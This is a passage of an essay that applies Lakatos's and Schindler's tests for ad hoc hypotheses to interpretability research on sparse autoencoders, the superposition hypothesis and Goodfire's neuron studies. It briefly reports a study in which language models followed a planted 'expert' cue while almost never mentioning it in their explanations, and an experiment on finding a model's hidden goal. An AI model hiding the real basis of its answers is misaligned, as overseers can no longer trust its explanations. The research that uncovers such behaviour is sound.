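Acc(E) is the probability that explanation E gives to the data, and k(E) is its complexity. E is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of this function, which means roughly that no small edit would raise its score. The medical example shows how the scoring works. Assume that each description treats every possible set of its remaining errors as equally likely, and count only the complexity added to "active on medical text":

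| Description | log Acc (bits) | Added complexity (bits) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, with 100 errors left over | −464 | 0 | −464 |
| The same, with a list of the 100 exceptions | 0 | 464 | −464 |
| Medical text except veterinary text | −138 | 20 | −158 |
| The same, with another 20-bit exception that removes three errors | −121 | 40 | −161 |

Listing the exceptions moves 464 bits from one column to the other and doesn't change the score. The veterinary clause raises the score by 306, so the original description was far from a maximum. The further exception adds slightly more bits than it removes, so the researcher should leave those three errors as they are.

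These results depend on the code. Someone who invented a one-bit name for the list of exceptions could raise its score to −1, unless we also count the bits needed to define the name. The results depend even more on which edits count as small. Ayonrinde and Jaburi count insertions, deletions, substitutions and transpositions of symbols as edits, and call two explanations close if a few edits separate them. Adding "except veterinary text" takes more than twenty insertions if the symbols are letters, but only one if they are whole phrases. With letters, almost any explanation is at a local maximum, because changing one letter usually produces nonsense.

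Ties cause another problem. Replacing Demeter with a goddess whose name is equally long leaves the score unchanged, so the myth is on a plateau. If a plateau counts as a local maximum, the formula may classify the myth as hard to vary, which is the opposite of what Deutsch intended. If it doesn't, a good explanation fails whenever one of its words has a synonym of the same length. The formula also uses the fit to existing data, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi introduce the idea by saying a modified explanation should do worse on new data. The formula is useful for comparing two particular revisions in an agreed code, but two people applying it separately can't yet expect to agree.

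### Is there a reason to believe the addition?

On a popular view, a hypothesis is ad hoc if its only support is the awkward result that prompted it. Friederich, Harlander and Karaca (2013), in *Philosophical perspectives on ad hoc hypotheses and the Higgs mechanism*, adopt the philosopher Jarrett Leplin's version of this view. On this view, a hypothesis can stop being ad hoc when other evidence supports it.

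Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, thinks this misdescribes how scientists judge hypotheses. Before anyone had seen Neptune, the only evidence for it was the odd orbit of Uranus that it was meant to explain, yet there is no sign that astronomers considered the hypothesis ad hoc. Physicists did complain when Hendrik Lorentz explained an experiment's failure to detect the earth's motion by proposing that objects shrink as they move through the ether. His proposal had a further testable consequence, but even Lorentz admitted that there was no reason to make one of the assumptions behind it.

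In Schindler's account, a hypothesis added to save a theory is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives a good reason to believe the hypothesis rather than its denial. Newton's mechanics, together with the irregular orbit, gave a good reason to expect another planet, but Lorentz's ether theory gave none to expect shrinking.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi convert this into a number, where E is the original explanation and B is the background knowledge:

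Ad hocness = P(H) − P(H | E, B)

A higher score means that a hypothesis is more ad hoc. Let H be the hypothesis that a separate latent takes over on veterinary text. If, to use invented numbers, H has a prior probability of 2% and a probability of 15% given what researchers know about SAEs, its ad hocness is 0.02 − 0.15 = −0.13, so it isn't ad hoc. Suppose instead that the exception was "except passages published on a Tuesday", and that nothing we know about the latent makes this more or less likely. Schindler would call it ad hoc because nothing supports it, but the formula gives it 0. A hypothesis gets a positive score only if the theory and background make it less likely. The score also can't exceed P(H), so an implausible rescue with a prior probability of 0.1% can never score above 0.001, however badly it fits with everything else. A ratio of the two probabilities would remove that limit,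 but there is a more basic problem, which is that these probabilities are rarely known.

Coherence with what we already believe is also a conservative standard. Copernicus explained why the stars didn't appear to shift as the Earth moved by supposing that they were much further away than anyone thought. His hypothesis was true, but it was ad hoc by Schindler's test because it didn't fit the accepted theories of the time. Schindler accepts that an ad hoc hypothesis may be the best one available. Interpretability has little accepted background theory, so a revision's failure to cohere with it is weak evidence against the revision. Schindler's test seems most useful for deciding which revision to try first, and Lakatos's for deciding whether it has succeeded.

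### Narrowing a claim about SAEs

Many revisions save a claim by narrowing it to fewer cases. Lakatos studied this in mathematics, where Euler had conjectured that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, for V corners, E edges and F faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cubic hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One response is to exclude all solids with holes, but this also excludes cases where the formula holds, such as a cube with a square tunnel through it, which gives 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. In the extreme, narrowing the claim leaves only the tautology that the formula holds wherever it holds, which no counterexample could refute.

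A recent change of scope in interpretability might look like the same manoeuvre. After SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting concepts and steering models, Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that these were the wrong tasks to judge them by. They claim that SAEs are especially good at discovering unknown concepts, such as those that predict how many people will click on a headline, even if they are less effective at acting on known ones, such as when checking whether a text mentions dogs.

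Peng, Movva and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher can't say beforehand which concept answers the question, even if it turns out to be a familiar one such as surprise. This definition doesn't depend on results, so anyone can classify a task before running it. If "unknown" just meant "whatever SAEs are good for", the claim would be true by definition.

They also give reasons for expecting the difference, so the revision isn't ad hoc by Schindler's test. Lost information makes SAEs worse at detection, and prompting has a built-in advantage in steering, but neither matters much to someone who needs a long list of precise candidate concepts. Errors also matter less in discovery, because researchers can check each candidate against the data and discard the bad ones.

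Lakatos's test is harder to pass because the results that suggested the distinction can't also confirm it. Those results include a comparison, by some of the same researchers, in which SAEs generated more statistically significant hypotheses about text than topic models or direct prompting did. But the revision does make new predictions. On new discovery tasks, SAEs should beat other methods of generating concepts, and they should compare better with those methods there than on tasks with known concepts.

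Results since then give the first prediction some support. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained SAEs on an image model's activations without labels, then checked whether the latents matched categories people had marked in a set of photographs. This is a good design because the categories were used to check the latents but not to train the SAEs. Two standard alternatives, clustering and principal component analysis (PCA, which finds the directions in which data vary most), did well on the usual numerical measures, but the paper found the SAEs' concepts more visually consistent. A third alternative, a form of matrix factorisation, was a strong competitor. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) adopts the distinction to justify using SAEs on text, which shows the distinction's influence but doesn't test it.

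Other results are less favourable. Finding a model's hidden goal is a discovery task, and in the experiment where SAEs helped with it, searching the training data by meaning also worked well. SAEs have also improved at steering, a task with known concepts. The 2026 version of the argument cites "increasingly positive results" there and no longer treats SAEs as hopeless for known concepts. That is a fair response to the evidence, but it makes the claim harder to falsify, because only repeated losses to simpler methods at discovery would now count clearly against it.

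A more daring proposal followed in October 2026. Discovery with SAEs is less interesting if the concepts depend on the dictionary, and larger dictionaries often seem to break up the features that smaller ones find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that a model has a fixed set of basic features and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more and more of them, starting with the most common in the training data. They then tested three consequences that go against the conventional view, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 entries on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers:

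- Features in small SAEs should persist. About 70% of those in SAEs with some 4,000 entries had matches in every larger SAE.
- SAEs trained on different collections of text should share features. Pairs of them shared 26–59%, whereas for PCA the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.
- A broad feature that disappears as the dictionary grows should return when the dictionary is larger still. The researchers found instances of this.

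The last prediction is the kind of novel fact Lakatos asked for, because the usual account of splitting gives no reason to expect the broad feature to return. The results are stronger evidence that SAE features are stable than that they are better for discovery. The theory also requires researchers to choose an appropriate sparsity. If someone blamed every missing match on the wrong sparsity, without an independent way to find the right one, the theory would soon be as hard to falsify as a list of exceptions.

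### Safeguards in practice

The simplest protection is to set numerical bars before the analysis. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, did this for a tiny transformer trained to keep track of nested brackets, before extending the work to nine separately trained copies of the language model Pythia-70m. Each bar compares the tiny network with an explicit specification of how it works:

| What the bar compares | Bar | Result |
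|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities (KL divergence, which is 0 if they are identical) | Below 0.0001 | Missed, at 1.74 times the limit |
| Weights (largest mean squared error) | Below 0.001 | Passed |
| Predicted and actual effects of patching a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Passed |
| Predicted and actual effects of ablating a component (correlation) | Above 0.99 | Passed |

McCann argues that a claim that misses such a bar has failed in a specific way, so researchers can't change its scope without saying so. For example, without a bar, a researcher could have described the near miss in the first row as close agreement.

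The three passes mean much less, as McCann admits. The specification came from the network's own weights, so the weights had to match. McCann's first method of predicting the patching effects failed badly, with correlations between −0.63 and 0.59 in five networks. The replacement passed only because its predictions equal the measured effects by a mathematical identity, apart from rounding. McCann had a sound reason for the change, since the first method is unreliable on fully trained networks. But fixing a threshold achieves little if researchers can still change what they compare with it.

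The informative test used one network's specification to predict the effects of interventions in others, but the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. This failure led McCann to propose that separately trained networks compute the same thing in rotated coordinates. The revision led to new predictions about Pythia, which succeeded.

A standard is also useless if a false explanation would meet it. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) therefore asks researchers to state, for the particular variable in each claim, a result that would show the claim is false. This goes further than disclosing causal assumptions.

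In the experiments, language models answered multiple-choice questions with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models almost never mentioned the expert when they explained their answers. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation that produces the explanation still uses the cue. In the most promising case, one set of directions recovered very accurately which option the cue had named, and editing the activations along them had a larger effect than editing along random directions with similar geometry. The stated falsifier was an equal effect from directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels. The scrambled-label directions produced 61–76% of the original effect, so most of that effect did not depend on which option the cue named.

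Eftekharizadeh also divided the questions into one set for developing the methods, one for choosing the remaining settings, and one for a final test that could be analysed only once. Switching methods after a failure on the final test was not allowed, because a researcher could otherwise keep trying methods until one passed by luck, as some regions of the dead salmon's brain did. Eftekharizadeh didn't change the criterion after a welcome result either. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits being compared had turned out to differ in size, so Eftekharizadeh reported the pass along with the other possible explanations for it.

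Each revision then needs fresh data. According to *Methodological Reflections on the MOND/Dark Matter Debate* (2023), Popper declined to say whether scientists should respond to a failure with a small adjustment or a bold new theory, and left it to new tests to show which was right. Test data becomes less reliable for this purpose as it is reused. Suppose someone tries 20 revisions of a description on the same 200 passages, and every version has a true error rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically score about 6%, and will look like an improvement until someone tests it on new text.

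When researchers change a standard, they should apply the new one to old successes as well as old failures. If five of ten explanations passed the old standard, and each of the ten has a 40% chance of passing the new one, rescoring only the five failures would add two passes on average, for a total of seven. Rescoring all ten would give about four passes.

In McCann's networks, for example, researchers compared the dictionary directions of SAEs trained on different networks and found that 98% of the features matched. Earlier work had treated similar matches as evidence that separate networks learn the same features. McCann applied a stricter test by checking whether an SAE trained on one network could reconstruct another's activations. The SAE did worse than a constant guess, but after a single rotation of the activations, it did nearly as well as on its own network. This partly supports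 the conclusion that separate networks learn the same features, but matching dictionary directions had not been good evidence for it.

### Room for exploration

One objection is that rules like these suit mature explanations and would stifle new ones. Max Planck proposed that energy comes in discrete amounts because this fit measurements of radiation, though he had no theoretical reason for it. Physicists then worked for decades to find a theory that explained why. Lakatos, too, thought that young research programmes may need special protection. In interpretability, nobody can say what would falsify an explanation of a latent before having some idea of what the latent does, and a threshold chosen before then may be a bad one.

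The safeguards restrict only what researchers may claim, so they can still try any idea. While working on the development questions, Eftekharizadeh revised the methods freely and abandoned two of them. The strict rules began only with the final test, and the paper reports the abandoned methods as well. An idea that occurs to someone while looking at test data can become the hypothesis for the next set of data. This is easy when researchers can collect another thousand passages in an hour. It is harder when they want to explain a single strange output, because they can't collect a second sample of the same event. The best they can do is predict what will happen when they vary the prompt.

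None of this determines how long exploration should last, so Feyerabend's question is still partly open. Researchers could answer it for themselves by stating at the start when they would stop, for example if a method hasn't beaten a simple baseline on any of three named tasks within a year. Any limit is somewhat arbitrary, and people will sometimes give up on a good idea too early. That is less serious for a field than for one person, because someone else can take up the idea again.

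## The superposition hypothesis as a test case for revision

Much of the work on SAEs depends on the superposition hypothesis, that neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because networks pack many features into overlapping directions. In October 2026, a researcher who had helped publish the best-known evidence for this hypothesis withdrew that evidence and proposed a different explanation. The dispute is a good test of the rules for revising explanations because people could stretch either hypothesis to fit almost any neuron.

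### From mixed neurons to SAEs

In 2020, *Zoom In* described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The paper also showed a circuit in which a car detector in one layer seemed to send its signal into neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing the car signal across neurons it also needed for other things, and that later neurons would recover the signal from the combination. They called this superposition.

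Sharing makes sense if the features are rarely present together. Suppose the non-negative numbers x and y measure how strongly two features are present, and the network has only one number, h, to store both. It can set h = x − y, then read x from positive values of h and y from negative ones. This works unless both features are present. If each is present on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, they clash on one input in 10,000. If each is present on half of inputs, they clash on a quarter of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks trained on artificial data share space in this way when features are rare enough. It also observed that neurons in large language models seldom seem to match a single feature.

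But neurons that respond to several features are only weak evidence of superposition. If one neuron computes x + y and another computes x − y, both respond to both features, but the network doesn't need superposition because it has as many neurons as features. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* separates the two ideas, and a commenter on it suggests that features may also seem mixed because the model uses a concept the researcher doesn't know. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics, for example, might see only a jumble of examples in a direction that tracks entropy.

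The superposition hypothesis led to a new prediction. If features are overlapping directions and few are present at once, a sparse dictionary should recover directions that are easier to describe than neurons. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and found many such directions, so the hypothesis had made progress by Lakatos's test. This success looks less impressive now that SAEs trained on randomised networks are known to get similar description scores.

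### Structure that packing doesn't explain

In its simplest form, the superposition hypothesis holds that a network arranges its features to interfere as little as possible. It doesn't predict which features will be neighbours. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. There are 360 ways to order seven items around a circle, ignoring rotations and reflections. If the days are equally common and never present together, all 360 cause the same interference, so avoiding interference can't explain why training produces calendar order. A better explanation is that calendar order is useful because it makes adding two days the same rotation from any starting day.

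The circle also counts against treating every feature as a single direction. An SAE can cover the circle with seven entries, one for each day, but a list of entries doesn't show that Tuesday follows Monday. Supporters of superposition can respond by allowing features to have several dimensions. This seems reasonable, but it leads to no new prediction until someone specifies which features will have them and what shape those features will form. For example, they could predict that anything that repeats in a cycle will form a circle.

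A more general doubt is whether any list of directions could fully describe a network. Suppose a model rarely uses an adjective twice in one paragraph because dozens of attention heads each slightly lower the scores of recent words. This behavior is reliable, but perhaps no activation represents it, in which case even a perfect list of features would omit it. So we can accept that many features are directions and still doubt the stronger claim that directions account for everything the network does. Anyone who hopes to show that a model is safe by checking all its features needs the stronger claim to be true.

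The bigger claim is also very hard to refute. When researchers can't find a direction for information that a model clearly uses, they can say that the dictionary was too small, that the feature has several dimensions, or that it is spread over several layers. Any of these might be true, but if all of them are always available, no failed search will ever count against the claim. Confirming the modest claim was not a severe test, because it was never likely to be false. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it had to represent more things than it had dimensions.

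### The withdrawn evidence

Nick Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that researchers can now understand most neurons directly, even in very large language models.

If the network had stored the car among the dog neurons, a later layer should read it back out. Cammarata says that none does, and he now considers the circuit an ordinary case of generalisation and composition. He and his colleagues published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of none from anyone else. According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both have.

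He is right to withdraw the circuit, because the reading back would distinguish a stored car feature from a dog neuron that happens to be slightly sensitive to cars. The withdrawal shows that a hypothesis behind years of research had weaker support than most people thought, though it doesn't rule out that some networks store features this way.

The retrained networks are stronger evidence against superposition. Cammarata blames InceptionV1's mixed neurons on its architecture, which made the later layers overflow, and on weak tools that made those layers look even messier. He and his colleagues found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original network. After he made architectural changes of a kind designed to help deep layers learn, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret, although the model size and training data were unchanged. If a shortage of neurons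 had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a neuron might cover all cars instead of one type of car, but he didn't find neurons starting to combine unrelated things.

He attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new functions from its earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might well think it had two unrelated functions.

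Cammarata works for Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, so it has a commercial interest in the claim that people can understand neural networks. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want independent replication, but it doesn't obviously favour either hypothesis. When superposition was the accepted view, Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* promoted Goodfire as having "successfully disentangled" it.

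### Why 1.7% and 90% are not comparable

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have a single main job, counting those whose job also has minor offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. In contrast, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

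The increase is striking, but the two figures measure different things. The 2023 project measured how well a written description predicted a neuron's activity, so a neuron with a single job could fail because the language model that wrote the description had missed that job. The 2026 estimate is about how many jobs a pole has and whether they are related. The newer language models are also much better at working this out.

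The two studies also count different units, poles and neurons. If every neuron had one job when positive and an unrelated job when negative, every pole would have one job even though no neuron did. The 2023 project also studied GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, so some of the difference may come from real changes in how networks develop. Running the new audit on GPT-2 XL would show how much of the increase is due to the model and how much to the method.

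Cammarata warns that his figure depends on what counts as "one thing", for example whether to lump together similar idioms in two languages. It also depends on whether weaker activations count. A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He estimates that the share of neurons without arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97% when he counts only strong activations, based on small samples he has studied more closely. He includes a number mainly because early reviewers felt lost without one, and he thinks the reason things share a neuron matters much more.

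### Goodfire's second study and outside tests

In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), by Tigges, Kowal, Cammarata and colleagues, listed three results that would have made neurons hopeless as units of study: single neurons rarely having identifiable roles, neurons responding strongly to a range of things that no short description covers, or descriptions failing to predict neurons' activity.

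They tested a mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of MLP neurons (the experts). Their main results were:

- Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss, or prediction error, by only 2.9%.
- Most neurons had either one role or one that mattered far more than the others.
- With a neuron's description, a judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
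- When a judge used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating it.
- The descriptions also allowed a model to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is the least impressive of these results because random passages are an easy test. The simulation is harder because it involves using the description to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each token. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

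*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026), extended the ablation test to 23 open models. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The number needed still rose, from about 14,000 to 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the three other families of ordinary models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

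inneratom-ai also point out that Goodfire's count leaves out a shared expert that processes every token. With this expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%, although ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models route tokens to experts. inneratom-ai haven't checked whether this is true of the model Goodfire used.

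These results matter mainly for whether clean neurons would make a network easy to understand. If an explanation of a single token has to mention 286,000 neurons, it will be extremely long even if each neuron needs only one line. The results don't show whether a neuron's functions are related, and the group has yet to test the 90% estimate.

The best outside support comes from a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active on two questions that have little in common, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once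 about 1% of the time or less. This result depends on how well their tool reads a neuron's output, but it comes from different researchers using a different method.

Neurons also seem to have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steer models about as well as trained methods do. The neurons themselves need no extra training, an advantage over SAEs.

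Other researchers were less impressed by the October essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Potts called it little more than a hunch, and that Nanda found it interesting but not a significant change to the big picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. That estimate could be right even if most neurons have one function, because knowing what each neuron responds to is very different from knowing how hundreds of thousands of them together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

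testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, replies to Goodfire by going back to one of the original reasons for mechanistic interpretability, which was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. An average over ordinary text is poor evidence about such situations. If a neuron has a second job on one passage in a million, ignoring that job will hardly affect the loss, but it might be the job a safety researcher needs to know about.

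### What each hypothesis rules out

Stated loosely, the superposition hypothesis rules out very little. It allows both mixed and clean neurons, since a feature's direction may happen to line up with a neuron. Cammarata rejects a stricter version, in which a network could have packed its concepts in many almost equally good ways, so which concepts share a neuron is nearly arbitrary. This version rules out a strong tendency for related concepts to share neurons. A network that packed its features well should even tend to keep related concepts apart, because they often occur together and would interfere more if they shared a neuron.

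Supporters could give up the strict version for neurons and keep superposition elsewhere. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream of a typical well-trained transformer that is near its full capacity, but not in its MLP neurons. She thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream.

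Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 25,600 MLP neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, so their output directions can't all be perpendicular. Unless many of the neurons write the same things, clean neurons make superposition in the residual stream more likely.

This revision narrows the claim but isn't ad hoc, because there are independent reasons for it and evidence could refute it. Linsefors cites the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, which found fewer active parts in a model's MLPs than there are neurons. If it had found many more parts than neurons, that would have counted against her view. The revision would also leave a role for SAEs trained on the residual stream. *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) still uses superposition as a general framework that connects artificial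 networks with biological ones.

Recursive generalisation is more specific about how mixed neurons arise. It implies that following a neuron through training should show its later functions developing from earlier ones, and that smaller networks should have broader neurons rather than more arbitrary ones. The retrained vision models support the second prediction, and Cammarata says the first has held wherever he has looked.

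The weak point is the word "related". Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare "Tornado" mode. We could connect the two through the weather, since Colorado has tornadoes, or through spelling, since both words end in "ado". Suppose a judge would accept 20 kinds of connection, such as topic, spelling, sound or place, and each has an independent 5% chance of linking two random concepts. The probability of at least one connection is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so a determined judge would find most random pairs "related".

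Cammarata reports that when his team's tool listed seemingly unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, they looked closer and found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. He says that a closer look almost always turns up a connection in such cases. He may well be right, but we would see the same thing if people kept looking until they found one. They could then explain away any mixed neuron by calling its other jobs "related offshoots", just as they can explain away any failure to find a feature by saying "there are more features in superposition".

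### Observations that would separate them

Several experiments would give different results under arbitrary packing and under growth by offshoots:

| Experiment | If packing is arbitrary | If jobs grow as offshoots |
|---|---|---|
| Ask judges to rate pairs of jobs, some from one neuron and some from two different neurons | They call both kinds of pair related about equally often | They call pairs from one neuron related much more often |
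| Follow a mixed neuron through training | A second job appears with no intermediate steps | The second job develops from the first by small steps |
| Train the same network from several random starts | The pairs that share a neuron change without any pattern | Similar kinds of pair keep sharing neurons |
| Train smaller versions of a network | More neurons combine unrelated things | Neurons cover broader concepts |
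| Trace how later layers use a mixed neuron | They combine it with other neurons to tell its jobs apart | They often treat its jobs alike |

The first experiment would probably take the least work, and it directly addresses the problem of judges who can find a connection between any two things. It would be most convincing if someone outside Goodfire picked the neurons at random and the judges didn't know which pairs were real. The results could also differ between models, or between early and late layers of one model, and then each hypothesis would be true of some neurons.

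The pairs from different neurons would also show how much to correct an estimate. Suppose judges call 93% of the real pairs related, and 60% of the pairs from different neurons. If they recognise every genuine connection and accept 60% of the pairs without one, about 83% of the real pairs are genuinely connected, because 0.83 + 0.17 × 0.6 ≈ 0.93. If they instead call 90% of the pairs from different neurons related, the same calculation gives 30%.
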